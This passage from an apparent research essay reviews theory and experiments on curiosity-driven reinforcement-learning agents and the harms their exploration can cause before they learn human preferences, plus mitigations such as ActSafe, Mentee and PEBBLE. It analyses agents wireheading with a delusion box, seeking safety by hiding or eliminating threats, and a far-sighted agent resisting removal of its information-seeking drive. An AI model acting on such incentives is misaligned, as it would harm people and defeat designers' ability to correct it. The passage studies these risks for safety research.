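| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out many hypotheses | No |

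The reinforcement-learning agent can choose to use the box without being certain that it exists. If the agent expects an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is greater than 1 / (2 − r), which is two thirds when r = 0.5.

The knowledge-seeker avoids the box because it wrote the program the box would run. It can already predict the program's output, so seeing it doesn't rule out any hypotheses about the world. The box would also hide the real observations while in use, so the agent couldn't learn from them.

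Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by putting each agent's program inside the environment, which could read and overwrite it. For comparison, they introduced a survival agent, which is rewarded only for keeping its original program.

- In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like the survival agent. The box gives it maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact, so protecting the program is all that is left to do.
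- The goal-seeker might look for a safe place before it uses the box. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to become safe.
- The prediction-seeker faces a dilemma. It has to watch the world to notice threats, but watching the world leads to prediction errors.
- The knowledge-seeker also protects its program, because it can't learn once it has lost the ability to choose intelligently. But survival alone doesn't earn it anything, so it may accept some danger in order to learn.

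Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. But an agent that behaves as designed can still be dangerous to people. An empowered agent might be satisfied with a large enough Dreamland, Thorstad's imagined network of harmless states, and the reinforcement-learning agent might be satisfied with its box. A knowledge-seeker would lose interest in any closed world once it had learned how that world worked, and would have to return to the world where people live.

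The result itself is also open to doubt, because Ring and Orseau support most of it with arguments rather than full proofs, as *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes. That paper adds that the knowledge-seeker's utility and discounting are very specialised. The agent's reward depends only on what it will know at one distant time, which makes it unusually patient.

The agent also seeks entropy, like the one that preferred the noisy screen at the left door. A box with a random-number generator inside would give it endless surprise, so it resists the box only if the box doesn't produce random observations. An agent rewarded for information gain should resist the box even with the generator inside, since it gets no reward for noise.

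The survival agent, by contrast, can become too cautious to learn. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step, then restores it, whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never takes the action again, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless or even useful.

### The theorem that curiosity kills the cat

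Requiring an agent to keep checking is one way to rule out such permanent mistakes, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this requirement is dangerous.

The agents receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, in an environment that never restarts. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value available from its current position. Because the comparison is with what is achievable from the current position, an agent stuck in an inescapable trap counts as optimal if it does as well as any agent could there.

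Under the theorem, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to such an agent. An event is accessible if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to carry out some fixed plan that has at least a certain chance, ε, of causing it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will either destroy itself or permanently lose the ability to do so, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. An advanced agent would normally have to lose many ordinary abilities before it could no longer destroy itself, since anyone who can drive a car, for example, can also drive it off a cliff.

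The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. An agent that reached a heaven could safely stop exploring. The theorem's conclusion holds even without this assumption for the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents, including BayesExp.

To illustrate the proof, suppose an agent has pulled a lever 100 times and gained nothing. Another computable environment is identical up to that point, but there the 101st pull brings a reward of 1 at every step forever. If the agent never pulled the lever again, its value in that environment would stay below 1 and so remain short of the best possible. It can't tell which environment it is in without pulling, so an agent guaranteed to be optimal in both has to pull again. The same argument applies after 101 pulls, or a million. The agent must therefore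 try every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

Now suppose each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. Its chance of surviving N pulls is 0.99ᴺ, which is about 37% for 100 pulls and 0.004% for 1,000. With infinitely many pulls, it is zero.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a weaker version for agents whose shortfall from the best value only has to disappear on average. With these agents, an event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities to cause it no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

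The proof also covers events other than the agent's own destruction. It defines events by what appears in the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards, so shredding a person's papers in view of its camera could be one. An asymptotically optimal agent that keeps getting the chance to shred them will eventually do it, unless it first loses the ability.

The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. If the agent pulled the lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would make 20 pulls in its first million steps and still have an 82% chance of being intact. Its eventual destruction would be certain, but could take longer than its makers' lifetimes. In a small experiment, though, Cohen and colleagues put the three asymptotically optimal agents in 10-by-10 grids where each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a permanent trap, and the agents quickly explored their way into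 one. The paper also introduces Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

### Which curious agents the theorem covers

The theorem applies to agents that have to do well in every computable environment, however unlikely. Most agents that people would call curious don't meet this standard. Cohen or one of his co-authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump.

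An agent that maximises expected reward can stop testing an action because another test would lower its expected reward. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to this step never coming, and its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the uncertain action once has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If a try at step 100 fails, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 99%. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying the action, even though it could still start giving rewards later.

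The proof doesn't carry over to a pure information-seeker with a finite-entropy prior either. It relies on an imagined environment that gives the maximum reward forever, which is impossible when total information gain is limited. This fits with Orseau and colleagues' result that the ideal information-seeker avoids inescapable traps, since a trap would keep it from learning other things. BayesExp lacks this protection because its threshold for exploring falls towards zero, so eventually even a tiny amount of information will justify a dangerous experiment.

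### When a curious agent takes the risk

An information-seeking agent can still destroy itself. Suppose it can spend one step opening a crate, which immediately gives it 2 bits and then has a 50% chance of exploding and destroying it. It can also read an archive, which safely provides 1 bit per step for 10 steps.

| Steps the agent looks ahead | Crate first | Archive only | Archive, then crate |
|---|---|---|---|
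| 1 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 3 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| 11 | 7 bits | 10 bits | 12 bits |

With a horizon of one step, the agent has no time to read the archive first, so it opens the crate immediately. With a longer horizon, it protects itself while it reads. In the last row, opening the crate first is worth 2 bits plus half of the archive's 10 bits, for a total of 7 bits, which is 3 bits less than never opening it.

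But the best plan in that row still ends with opening the crate. Once the agent has finished the archive, destruction would not deprive it of any more information, so it has no reason to avoid a 50% chance of being destroyed. It is cautious only while it has safe information left to collect. If the archive received a new bit at every step, the agent would put off opening the crate indefinitely, so a rich environment both prolongs its self-preservation and strengthens its reasons to gather resources.

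The crate resembles the simpleton gambit, a thought experiment that LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* traces to Ring and Orseau. An agent is offered a larger reward than it could get any other way, in exchange for its ability to act. A utility-maximising agent accepts. Similarly, an information-seeker whose only other prospect is the archive would accept certain destruction in exchange for 11 bits if the offer were available only now.

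The plan also depends on what the agent believes about the danger. If it wrongly thinks the crate is safe, it expects to gain 12 bits whatever the order of opening and reading. With even slight discounting, it opens the crate first to get the 2 bits sooner. An exaggerated fear of the crate can also persist. Aslanides describes a theorem that one can construct a prior whose bias the agent never overcomes. A passive observer with enough data would correct the mistake, but an agent that avoids an action never collects the data that would show the action is harmless.

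Children face a similar problem. Cohen and colleagues note that parents try to make a child's surroundings safe to explore, so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck. By the time children are on their own, they should know enough to recognise which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

An agent may also be able to learn about a danger without exposing itself to it. Suppose it thinks a cable is equally likely to be live or dead, and touching a live cable would destroy it before it could learn anything. Touching the cable gives it 1 bit of information if it survives, or half a bit on average. A voltmeter gives it the full bit safely. Curiosity alone therefore gives the agent a reason to acquire a voltmeter and use it instead of touching the cable.

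Practical agents are less well protected than this ideal one. DreamerV3's world model predicts whether an episode will continue, but it learns this from episodes that have ended, and a robot with only one life has no such data about itself. Plan2Explore's predictors tend to disagree most in unfamiliar situations, which could include fatal ones. Unless such an agent can generalise from minor damage or from records of other machines, it may seek out a deadly place because the place is unfamiliar. The risk of self-destruction is therefore probably greatest early on, when the agent knows little and plans only a few steps ahead. An agent that survives this period and learns to plan further ahead has more reason to protect itself and acquire what it needs to keep learning.

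## Exploration that comes before value learning

The period when a curious agent is most likely to destroy itself is also when it knows least about what people want. In Plan2Explore's two-phase scheme, the agent explores first and gets its task afterwards. A designer who wanted such an agent to respect human preferences would probably teach it to do so at the same late stage. This gives a reason to worry about curious agents even if value learning eventually works:

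1. The agent explores before its objective reflects any evidence of what people want.
2. Exploring makes the agent more competent and gives it a model of people.
3. Some of the things it tries have permanent effects.
4. The drive to explore may outlast value learning.

Premises 1 and 3 imply that the agent may do permanent harm before anyone has taught it what to avoid. Premises 2 and 4 concern what happens later, when the agent could keep exploring in ways that harm people and would be better at it. A designer might be able to switch off the drive after the exploration phase, but that wouldn't recover any papers already lost.

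### What an agent must try to be ready for any task

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an agent must explore to be ready for any task. Their environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. While exploring, the agent sees where its actions lead but receives no reward. It then loses access to the environment and receives a reward function, which may be chosen to be difficult, and must find a nearly optimal policy from its data alone. The same data must work for every possible reward function.

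Their algorithm rewards the agent for being in each state in turn, so that it learns a policy for reaching that state as reliably as it can. When the agent arrives, it picks an action at random. The algorithm then runs a random selection of these policies, counts which states each action led to, and uses the counts as its model for planning.

The agent can skip a state only if the state is almost unreachable. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant if some policy reaches it with a probability of at least δ, and they set

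δ = ε / (2SH²)

where ε controls how far the final policy may fall short of the best one. With 100 states, 10 steps per episode and ε = 0.1, δ is 0.000005. The agent therefore has to cover every state that it could reach once in 200,000 episodes if it tried as hard as possible. Whether people would want it to go there makes no difference, because somebody might later reward exactly that state.

Preparing for every task is also slow. Jin and colleagues proved that it takes on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes, compared with SAH²/ε² for a single reward function that the agent knows from the start. With 10 actions per state, and leaving out constants and logarithms, that is about a billion episodes in the first case and 10 million in the second.

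In an appendix, they analyse a simpler agent that resembles one driven by visit counts. It receives a reward of 1 in any state where it hasn't yet tried every action m times, and 0 everywhere else. This agent also covers the whole environment, though it needs far more episodes. With m = 5, it would keep returning to the machine room until it had started the machine five times.

### A thousand things to try

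Suppose an agent explores a building with 100 states and 10 possible actions in each, or 1,000 state–action pairs. Ten of these pairs cause permanent harm, such as shredding someone's papers or letting a dog out onto a busy road. If the agent tries every pair before a person gives it the first preference label (a judgement that one outcome is better than another), it will have caused all ten harms by then.

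Stopping early helps less than one might expect. If the agent picks pairs at random, its chances are as follows:

| Pairs tried before the first label | Harmful acts on average | Chance of no harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 35% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0% |

This example uses the logic of Jin and colleagues' theory but not its theorems, which assume that the environment resets before every episode. In a building that never resets, one mistake could lock the agent out of half the rooms and prevent it from ever collecting all the data the theory requires. The example fits a robot that somebody carries back to its charging station every evening. This resets the robot's position but doesn't restore the papers.

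The example also assumes that the agent learns nothing about one pair from trying another. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the theory to environments where a list of features describes each state and action, so that experience with one pair carries over to similar pairs. If eight of the ten harmful acts consisted of feeding different papers into the same shredder, the agent might be able to predict all eight after shredding one paper, and would then do three harmful acts instead of ten.

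Preparing for fewer reward functions might also reduce the exploration an agent needs. Jin and colleagues' lower bound applies to an agent that must be ready for any reward function, and they leave open whether an agent facing a small, fixed set could explore less. An agent that knew it would never be rewarded for letting the dog out could leave that door alone. But it would have to know this before it explored, so it would need some value learning first.

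Practical agents fall well short of full coverage. In Craftax, the best curiosity objective that Keller and colleagues tested scored only about half as high as an agent trained on the task. A curiosity-driven agent would probably miss some of the ten harmful acts too, but not because they were harmful. If a harmful act had the most uncertain result, it might be one of the first the agent tried.

The damage depends on where the agent explores. All ten acts are harmless in a simulator, and a robot arm bolted to a table can break only what somebody puts on the table. The permanent effects in premise 3 therefore matter mainly for agents that explore in places people use. Designers have some reason to let agents explore there, since much of the real building will still be new to an agent that has explored only a simulator.

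### PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) describes a system that explores before it learns what people want. For its first 10,000 steps, the agent receives only an intrinsic reward, which grows with the distance between its current state and similar states in its memory. This pushes it to visit a wide range of states. According to Jin and colleagues, a policy that did this perfectly would give much the same coverage as their own method.

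A teacher then watches pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which clip is better. The agent learns a reward function from the answers by assuming that

P(teacher prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards in the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the teacher should prefer the first clip 73% of the time. Each time its estimate of the reward function changes, the agent relabels all its past experience with the new rewards. It then trains on this experience and asks more questions.

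Lee and colleagues had their agent explore first because an untrained agent moves at random, and a person can hardly tell which of two clips of random movement is better. With a simulated four-legged robot, exploring first made the agent learn faster and reach better final performance. In three simulated movement tasks, their method, PEBBLE, matched an agent trained on the true reward after 1,400 comparisons. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons in these tests.

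In some smaller tests, the researchers acted as teachers. They used 50 comparisons to teach a one-legged body to do a backflip and 200 to teach a two-legged body to walk on both legs. The benchmark's own reward had produced an agent that scored full marks while using only one leg.

PEBBLE fits premise 1 exactly, and its 10,000 steps would be enough to try each of the thousand pairs ten times. The teacher labels clips of things the agent has already done, so a teacher who sees the agent shred a paper can discourage it from shredding another but can't save the first. But asking a person about all 1,000 pairs in advance would take nearly as many answers as PEBBLE needed to learn a whole task. In a simulator, where steps are easy to run and people's time is scarce, it makes sense to explore first.

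### What has followed PEBBLE

Researchers still put exploration before value learning. All the methods that *PRIMT* (2025) compares build on PEBBLE and keep its exploration phase. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also starts with PEBBLE's exploration phase, then uses 100 preference labels for a simulated walking task and 1,000 for opening a door.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained entirely on stored data without rewards. The agent learns a family of policies, each linked to a list of numbers that represents a possible task. It then uses preference labels to find the list that best fits the clips people liked, and adjusts what it has learned to match. According to the paper, this takes considerably fewer labels than rival methods in simulated walking, navigation and object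 handling.

The agent in this scheme doesn't explore, but somebody or something had to collect its data. If another robot collected it by trying everything in a building, the harm has already happened. If the data came from people going about their work, it probably contains few disasters, though the agent will learn little from it about how disasters start.

The agent in *UBP2* (2026) learns both its reward function and its model of the environment with no data collected beforehand, so it receives preference feedback while it is still learning how the environment works. *UBP2* shows that an agent doesn't have to finish exploring before it starts learning what people prefer, though this agent still explores to reduce its uncertainty.

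Premise 1 describes the most capable current AI systems less well, because they first learn from a huge amount of human writing, which is full of evidence about what people want. This evidence doesn't guarantee that a system will act on what people want, but a robot controlled by such a system could at least predict that the dog's owner would be upset. Plan2Explore couldn't predict this until it had seen something similar.

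### Whether exploring first makes value learning easier

The first half of premise 2, that exploring makes an agent more competent, has good support in simulation. In Plan2Explore, the agent learned a single world model that it could then use for several tasks it knew nothing about while exploring. The second half, that the agent would also learn about people, is a guess, because these environments contained no people.

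If the agent did learn about people, that could be a reason to explore first, because an agent with a good model of people needs to ask them fewer questions. Suppose an owner's wishes could take any of 64 equally likely forms. Each answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most 1 bit, so the agent needs at least six answers. If it has noticed that people lock up what they value and throw away what they don't, it might rule out all but eight forms, and three answers would then be enough.

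The agent's mistakes in this example also do more harm. If it has wrongly ruled out what the owner really wants, it can't find that out by asking about the remaining eight possibilities. An agent that had assumed less would have taken longer but reached the right answer.

PEBBLE gives this argument some indirect support. Exploring first made the teacher's answers more useful, but only because the agent had learned to move in ways worth comparing, and it had learned nothing about the teacher. The results support the claim that knowing an environment makes it easier to learn a goal in it. The same is probably true of knowing about people, but experiments on a simulated robot can't show that.

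Exploring can also damage the evidence that value learning relies on. If an agent shreds its owner's papers while exploring, the owner may become wary of it and answer its questions differently, or refuse to have it in the building. An agent trying to learn people's preferences would have a reason to avoid this, but a purely curious agent would have one only if it expected the owner's cooperation to be informative later.

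An agent can use a model of people both to serve them and to get around them. For example, the model can help it work out when to ask its owner a question and when the owner will be out. Premise 2 is therefore a reason for concern only if value learning fails or if some other drive still competes with what the agent has learned. Premise 4 covers the second possibility.

### When designers discard the drive

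Plan2Explore's curiosity drive belongs to its exploration policy, which is no longer used once the agent has a task. Only the stored data and the world model remain. The world model doesn't rank any future above another, so it has no goals that could conflict with human preferences, and premise 4 is false of this design.

The exploration drive still has some effects after the exploration phase ends. The world model will be most accurate about whatever the explorer found novel, which may not be what matters to people. Designers may also rerun the exploration policy to update the model when the agent moves to a new building. This brings the drive back, and by then the agent may have a much better world model to explore with.

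PEBBLE discards the intrinsic reward but keeps the exploration policy as the starting point for further training. The agent therefore begins its task still inclined to explore, and loses that tendency only as it trains on the learned reward. This seems to have helped in Lee and colleagues' tests. It would be less desirable in a building with people in it, because the agent's tendency to try unfamiliar things would at first outweigh anything it had learned from the labels.

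### When the drive stays in the reward

Many designers add a curiosity bonus to the task reward instead and leave it there:

reward = task reward + β × curiosity bonus

The weight β determines how much curiosity counts. *DREAMer-VXS* (Chakraborty, 2025) uses a reward of this kind for a simulated ground vehicle that navigates with a laser scanner, with a bonus for situations that its world model predicts badly. Chakraborty reports that the vehicle reached expert performance with 90% fewer interactions than a standard agent without a world model. The vehicle's task is to explore unknown spaces, so the bonus and the task mostly favour the same behaviour.

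They can also conflict. Suppose an agent has learned that the papers behind the middle door are a life's work, and that shredding them carries a penalty of 10. Starting the machine still provides 2 bits of information, which earn a bonus of 2β, so the total reward is 2β − 10. Leaving the machine alone gives 0, so the agent starts it when β is greater than 5.

This threshold depends on how well value learning has gone. If the agent thinks there is only a 10% chance that the papers are valuable, the expected cost is 1 and the bonus outweighs it when β is above 0.5. Errors in the learned reward have a similar effect. When Yang, Hsu and colleagues fitted a reward function to preference labels in the usual way, its predictions bunched towards the middle of the range and missed much of the true pattern. If the same thing happened here and the agent learned a cost of 2 instead of 10, it would start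 the machine for any β above 1.

A bonus can also outweigh the reward for an ordinary task, where the only harm is lost time. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends filing. It can instead spend a step on an unfamiliar filing cabinet, which provides 2 bits of information the first time and half as much each time after that, or on a screen that always provides 3 bits of surprise. The table compares an agent rewarded for information gain with one rewarded for surprise at the screen, over 1,000 steps.

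| Weight β | Steps spent on the cabinet | Steps spent on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 |

The agent rewarded for information gain soon returns to work even when β is large, but the agent rewarded for surprise never returns if β is greater than a third. An empowerment bonus would behave more like the surprise bonus, because neither runs out.

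A fading bonus therefore interferes little with the filing, but the agent could still shred the papers before the bonus fades, since that takes only one step. A small β offers some protection, but designers may find it hard to tell what counts as small. For example, the size of Plan2Explore's reward depends on its encoder and on a scaling factor that its designers chose. PEBBLE divides its intrinsic reward by a running estimate of how much that reward varies. This is harmless in PEBBLE because it drops the reward before the task begins, but in an agent that kept its bonus, the divisor would shrink along with the bonus and could stop it from fading.

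### Whether an advanced agent needs a curiosity drive

Designers could avoid this conflict by leaving the drive out, if a capable agent can do without it. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it can. An agent needs to investigate things to achieve its goals, but it doesn't have to value investigation for its own sake. It can estimate how useful a piece of information would be, which decision theorists call the value of information, and look for it when the benefit outweighs the effort.

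One objection is that curiosity can lead to useful discoveries nobody could have predicted, such as treasure buried under an odd patch of ground. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent can learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. Suppose digging costs 1, and one odd patch in 50 hides something worth 100. Each dig then gains 1 on average after its cost, so the agent should dig even if it has no particular reason to expect treasure in this patch and no interest in the soil itself.

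Unlike an information-seeker, an agent like this would place no value on the 2 bits it gets from learning the machine's rule, because the rule is useless for filing. If the rule were useful, an agent that cared about the papers would weigh the benefit against losing them, but an agent with no concern for the owner would shred them for any rule that improved its filing. When the value of information replaces curiosity, whether an agent's investigations are good or bad depends on its other goals.

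Yudkowsky and Soares think this calculation is the most likely way for a superintelligence to decide what to investigate, because it wastes no effort on useless puzzles. They add that an AI that began with a curiosity drive might replace it with the calculation, given the chance. They don't regard either outcome as certain.

Byrnes thinks AI will need a curiosity drive, at least at first. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (third part revised January 2026), he describes this as a bootstrapping problem. An AI that knows a lot about the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell can look for surprises because it has learned that doing so helps. An AI that has just started learning knows nothing about solar cells or which surprises are useful, so it needs a reward for seeking new information. Designers could probably turn this reward off later.

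Byrnes also thinks the drive makes alignment harder, because an AI might satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people value. For example, it might want to rescue a man from a burning house but also want to see how he behaves inside it. If Byrnes is right about both points, designers will need the drive when the AI has not yet learned anything about human values, which supports premise 1. His suggestion that designers could turn the drive off later weakens premise 4.

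Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a mature superintelligence, and Byrnes also expects a mature AI to manage without a curiosity drive, so their dispute is about early training. DreamerV3's success in *Minecraft* without a curiosity reward counts somewhat against Byrnes, although milestone rewards guided the agent. His argument is also weaker for a system that learns from human writing first, because that writing contains a good deal of information about what is worth finding out. A fleet of robots that pooled its experience might also need less curiosity, since one robot's accidental discovery would be available to all the others.

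Turning off an agent's information-seeking drive could be difficult if the agent is already capable. Suppose a far-sighted agent expects to learn 300 bits with the drive and 50 without it. Its present objective is to gain information, so the prospect of learning 250 fewer bits gives it a reason to prevent the change. Plan2Explore doesn't have this problem, because nothing its explorer can do in a simulator affects which reward its designers use next. The far-sighted agent's incentive suggests that designers should remove the drive early, before the agent understands that they can.

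### Where researchers use these drives, and what they have not tested

Much of the work with these drives in 2025 and 2026 took place in simulation, from grid worlds and games to robot arms and cars. Curious agents have also controlled laboratory robots, such as Pathak and colleagues' arm in 2019. Researchers have also tried novelty bonuses in language-model training, usually on top of a reward for correct or preferred answers, to keep a model from settling too early on one kind of answer. Such a bonus is a persisting drive, but it rewards unusual text rather than unusual experiments on the world.

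None of the simulated experiments included people whom the agent could harm. PEBBLE's teachers had preferences about how a simulated body moved, but the agent couldn't damage anything of theirs while it explored. The experiments therefore don't show how much permanent harm an agent would do before receiving its first label, whether it would learn enough about people to need fewer labels, or how large a leftover bonus would have to be to override what the agent had learned from the labels.

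Researchers could begin to answer these questions safely in simulation. They could add a few permanent, harmful actions to a grid world, let an agent explore it without resets, and only then supply preference labels from a simulated owner. Comparing runs in which the agent keeps its curiosity bonus after the labels arrive with runs in which it loses the bonus would test premise 4 directly. Cohen and colleagues' grids, in which agents soon explored their way into permanent traps, already have most of the features this test would need.

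## Ways to make exploration take account of people

A designer who wants a curious agent to spare the papers behind the middle door can limit what it explores, change what it finds interesting, or have it ask the owner before it acts. The designer can also replace curiosity with a reward for increasing the owner's options. Researchers have tried versions of all four approaches, which differ mainly in who must anticipate the papers and in what the agent does when it meets something nobody anticipated.

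### Exploring within a limit on harm

ActSafe, which As, Sukhija and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets an agent seek information only while its expected harm, as measured by a cost function, stays below a limit. The agent learns a probabilistic model of its environment and favours plans whose outcomes it is uncertain about, because it can learn more from them. But when it checks a plan against the limit, it assumes the worst outcome that is still plausible under its model. The agent starts with behaviour that people already know is safe and tries more as its model improves.

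Suppose the limit is 1 and shredding the papers costs 10.

| Action | Information gain | Plausible cost | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the machine | 2 bits | 10 | No |
| Open an unfamiliar cupboard | 3 bits | 0 to 4 | No |
| Open another drawer in a familiar desk | 1 bit | 0 to 0.5 | Yes |
| Start the machine, if nobody listed the papers as a cost | 2 bits | 0 | Yes |

The agent leaves the cupboard alone because something fragile might be inside, so the limit does cover unfamiliar places. But it covers only the kinds of harm that somebody defined. In the last row, the agent correctly predicts a cost of zero, with no uncertainty, and shreds the papers.

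As and colleagues proved that the agent stays within its limit throughout learning, given certain assumptions about how regular the environment and the costs are. They also built a version that learns from images, and it explored well in simulated safety benchmarks. Both the proof and the practical version rely on good estimates of uncertainty. If every model in an ensemble wrongly predicts that the cupboard is empty, pessimism won't keep the agent from opening it.

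### A curiosity bonus with a safety gate

A designer can also attach the condition to the curiosity reward itself. Sheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreVLA*, did this with a driving model that had learned from recordings of human drivers. The model proposes several routes through a recorded scene and predicts the images that the car's camera would capture along each one. If it is very uncertain about those images, the route counts as novel. A separate driving score between 0 and 1 rates each route for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The reward is

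driving score + λ × novelty, if the driving score is above a threshold

driving score alone, otherwise

where λ sets the strength of the bonus. The researchers then compared the average driving score, out of 100, after training with different rewards:

| Reward after the imitation stage | Driving score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 88.50 |
| Novelty only | 88.53 |
| Driving score only | 90.19 |
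| Driving score and novelty, with a threshold of 0.9 | 90.36 |

The driving score produced nearly all the improvement. Novelty added 0.17 points, which is small enough that another set of training runs might not reproduce it. The gate mattered even less, since lowering the threshold to 0 still gave 90.25. Sheng and colleagues explain that about 99% of the proposed routes already scored above 0.6, so the lower thresholds had little to filter out. We therefore can't learn much from this experiment about how a gate would work for an agent that often proposes dangerous actions.

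The novelty measure picked out real differences in behaviour. In 1,000 scenes on straight roads, changing the car's speed moved it an average of 5.82 metres from the human driver's path but gave a novelty of only 0.04, while changing its direction moved it 2.15 metres and gave 0.29. But the measure is the entropy of the predicted images, so it mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. A route past a crowded crossing might keep earning a bonus because crowds are hard to predict.

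The agent can also trade safety for novelty above the gate's threshold of 0.9. Suppose one route has a driving score of 0.97 and a novelty of 0.04, and another has a driving score of 0.91 and a novelty of 0.29. Both pass the gate, but the second earns the higher reward whenever λ is greater than 0.24, even though its driving is worse.

The people who wrote the driving score decided what counts as safe. The score can rate a route no human driver took, but only for the hazards on its list. The other road users in the recordings don't react to what the car does. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that training on recordings gives the model few chances to learn to recover from its own mistakes.

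### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Designers don't need to list hazards if someone who knows them does the exploring. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee to work this way, in response to their proof that an agent that keeps trying everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated. At each step, Mentee either takes the action it expects to bring the most reward or hands control to a mentor and watches. The more it expects to learn about the environment or the mentor's behavior by watching, the more likely it is to hand over control.

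Mentee's prior has finite entropy, so it can learn only a limited amount. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, and that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. A simple imitator could at best do as well as the person it copied.

Mentee ran in the same grids that had trapped the three asymptotically optimal agents. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of its steps. It earned more reward than the mentor or any of the other three agents.

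A mentor can protect things without describing them. An owner acting as mentor in the building would never start the machine, so Mentee would never start it to learn its rule. But the mentor must be competent. Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent learning to fly should have a pilot as its mentor.

The protection covers only exploration. Suppose the mentor presses the green button on ten machines and each one gives a reward. The shredder has a green button too, and Mentee might press it because it confidently predicts another reward. Cohen and colleagues say their results don't guarantee the agent's safety overall, because it could generalise badly while pursuing reward.

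They discuss two stricter designs. Vanessa Kosoy's agent takes an action only in states where it has seen the mentor take it. This would rule out the shredder, but it works only in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. In the other design, a person watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. This interferes less, but the person has to recognise the danger in time. People avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of trying them, and they might not see what was wrong if an agent began one.

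### Costs that training cannot change

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes building protections into the agent's objective. The agent plans in a world model to minimise a cost. Designers fix one part of this cost, the intrinsic cost, and learning cannot alter it. A trainable critic predicts how much intrinsic cost the agent will incur later. The intrinsic cost could include both a drive to explore and a penalty for hurting people.

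A fixed penalty has an advantage over a learned one, because the agent can't unlearn it. But the penalty has to detect harm from the world model's latent states, and what those states represent can change as the model learns. Suppose designers find a pattern in the latent state that indicates a person in distress, and write a penalty for it. After another month of training, the same pattern might indicate a person lying down, and the unchanged formula would penalise the wrong thing.

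LeCun's paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Later work has mostly tested its account of prediction and planning. For example, V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta released in 2025, controls a robot arm by choosing actions whose predicted result resembles a picture of the goal. That objective is specific to the task and does not account for people nearby, so the penalties that would protect them remain largely untested.

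### Borrowing people's sense of what is interesting

Byrnes worried that a curious AI would spend its time on the colours of pebbles. OMNI, which Zhang, Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by using a language model to help choose the agent's tasks. The agent has a long list of possible tasks and measures how fast it is improving at each. The language model takes the tasks the agent already does well and picks others that people would find interesting. An agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood could keep making progress by collecting two pieces and then three, but the language model would reject these as trivial variations. In a game similar to *Minecraft*, OMNI learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents that chose tasks at random or only by how fast they were improving.

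SENSEI (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to world-model agents. A vision-language model compares pairs of images from earlier exploration and picks the more interesting one. A small network is trained on these choices to score images, and the world model learns to predict the score, so the agent can look for interesting scenes in imagined rollouts. The agent also receives a reward for model disagreement, as in Plan2Explore, which encourages it to try something new once it reaches an interesting scene. A simulated robot arm trained this way handled the objects on its desk more than one trained with Plan2Explore.

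To see what this would do for the owner, suppose the agent's reward is the sum of an interest score and a novelty score:

| Scene | Interest | Novelty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar stains on a wall | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| A neat stack of papers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A machine shredding papers | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The interest score stops the agent from seeking out stains but leads it to the shredder instead. People slow down to look at car crashes and photograph fires, so a model that learned from what people chose to write about and photograph will probably rate disasters as interesting too.

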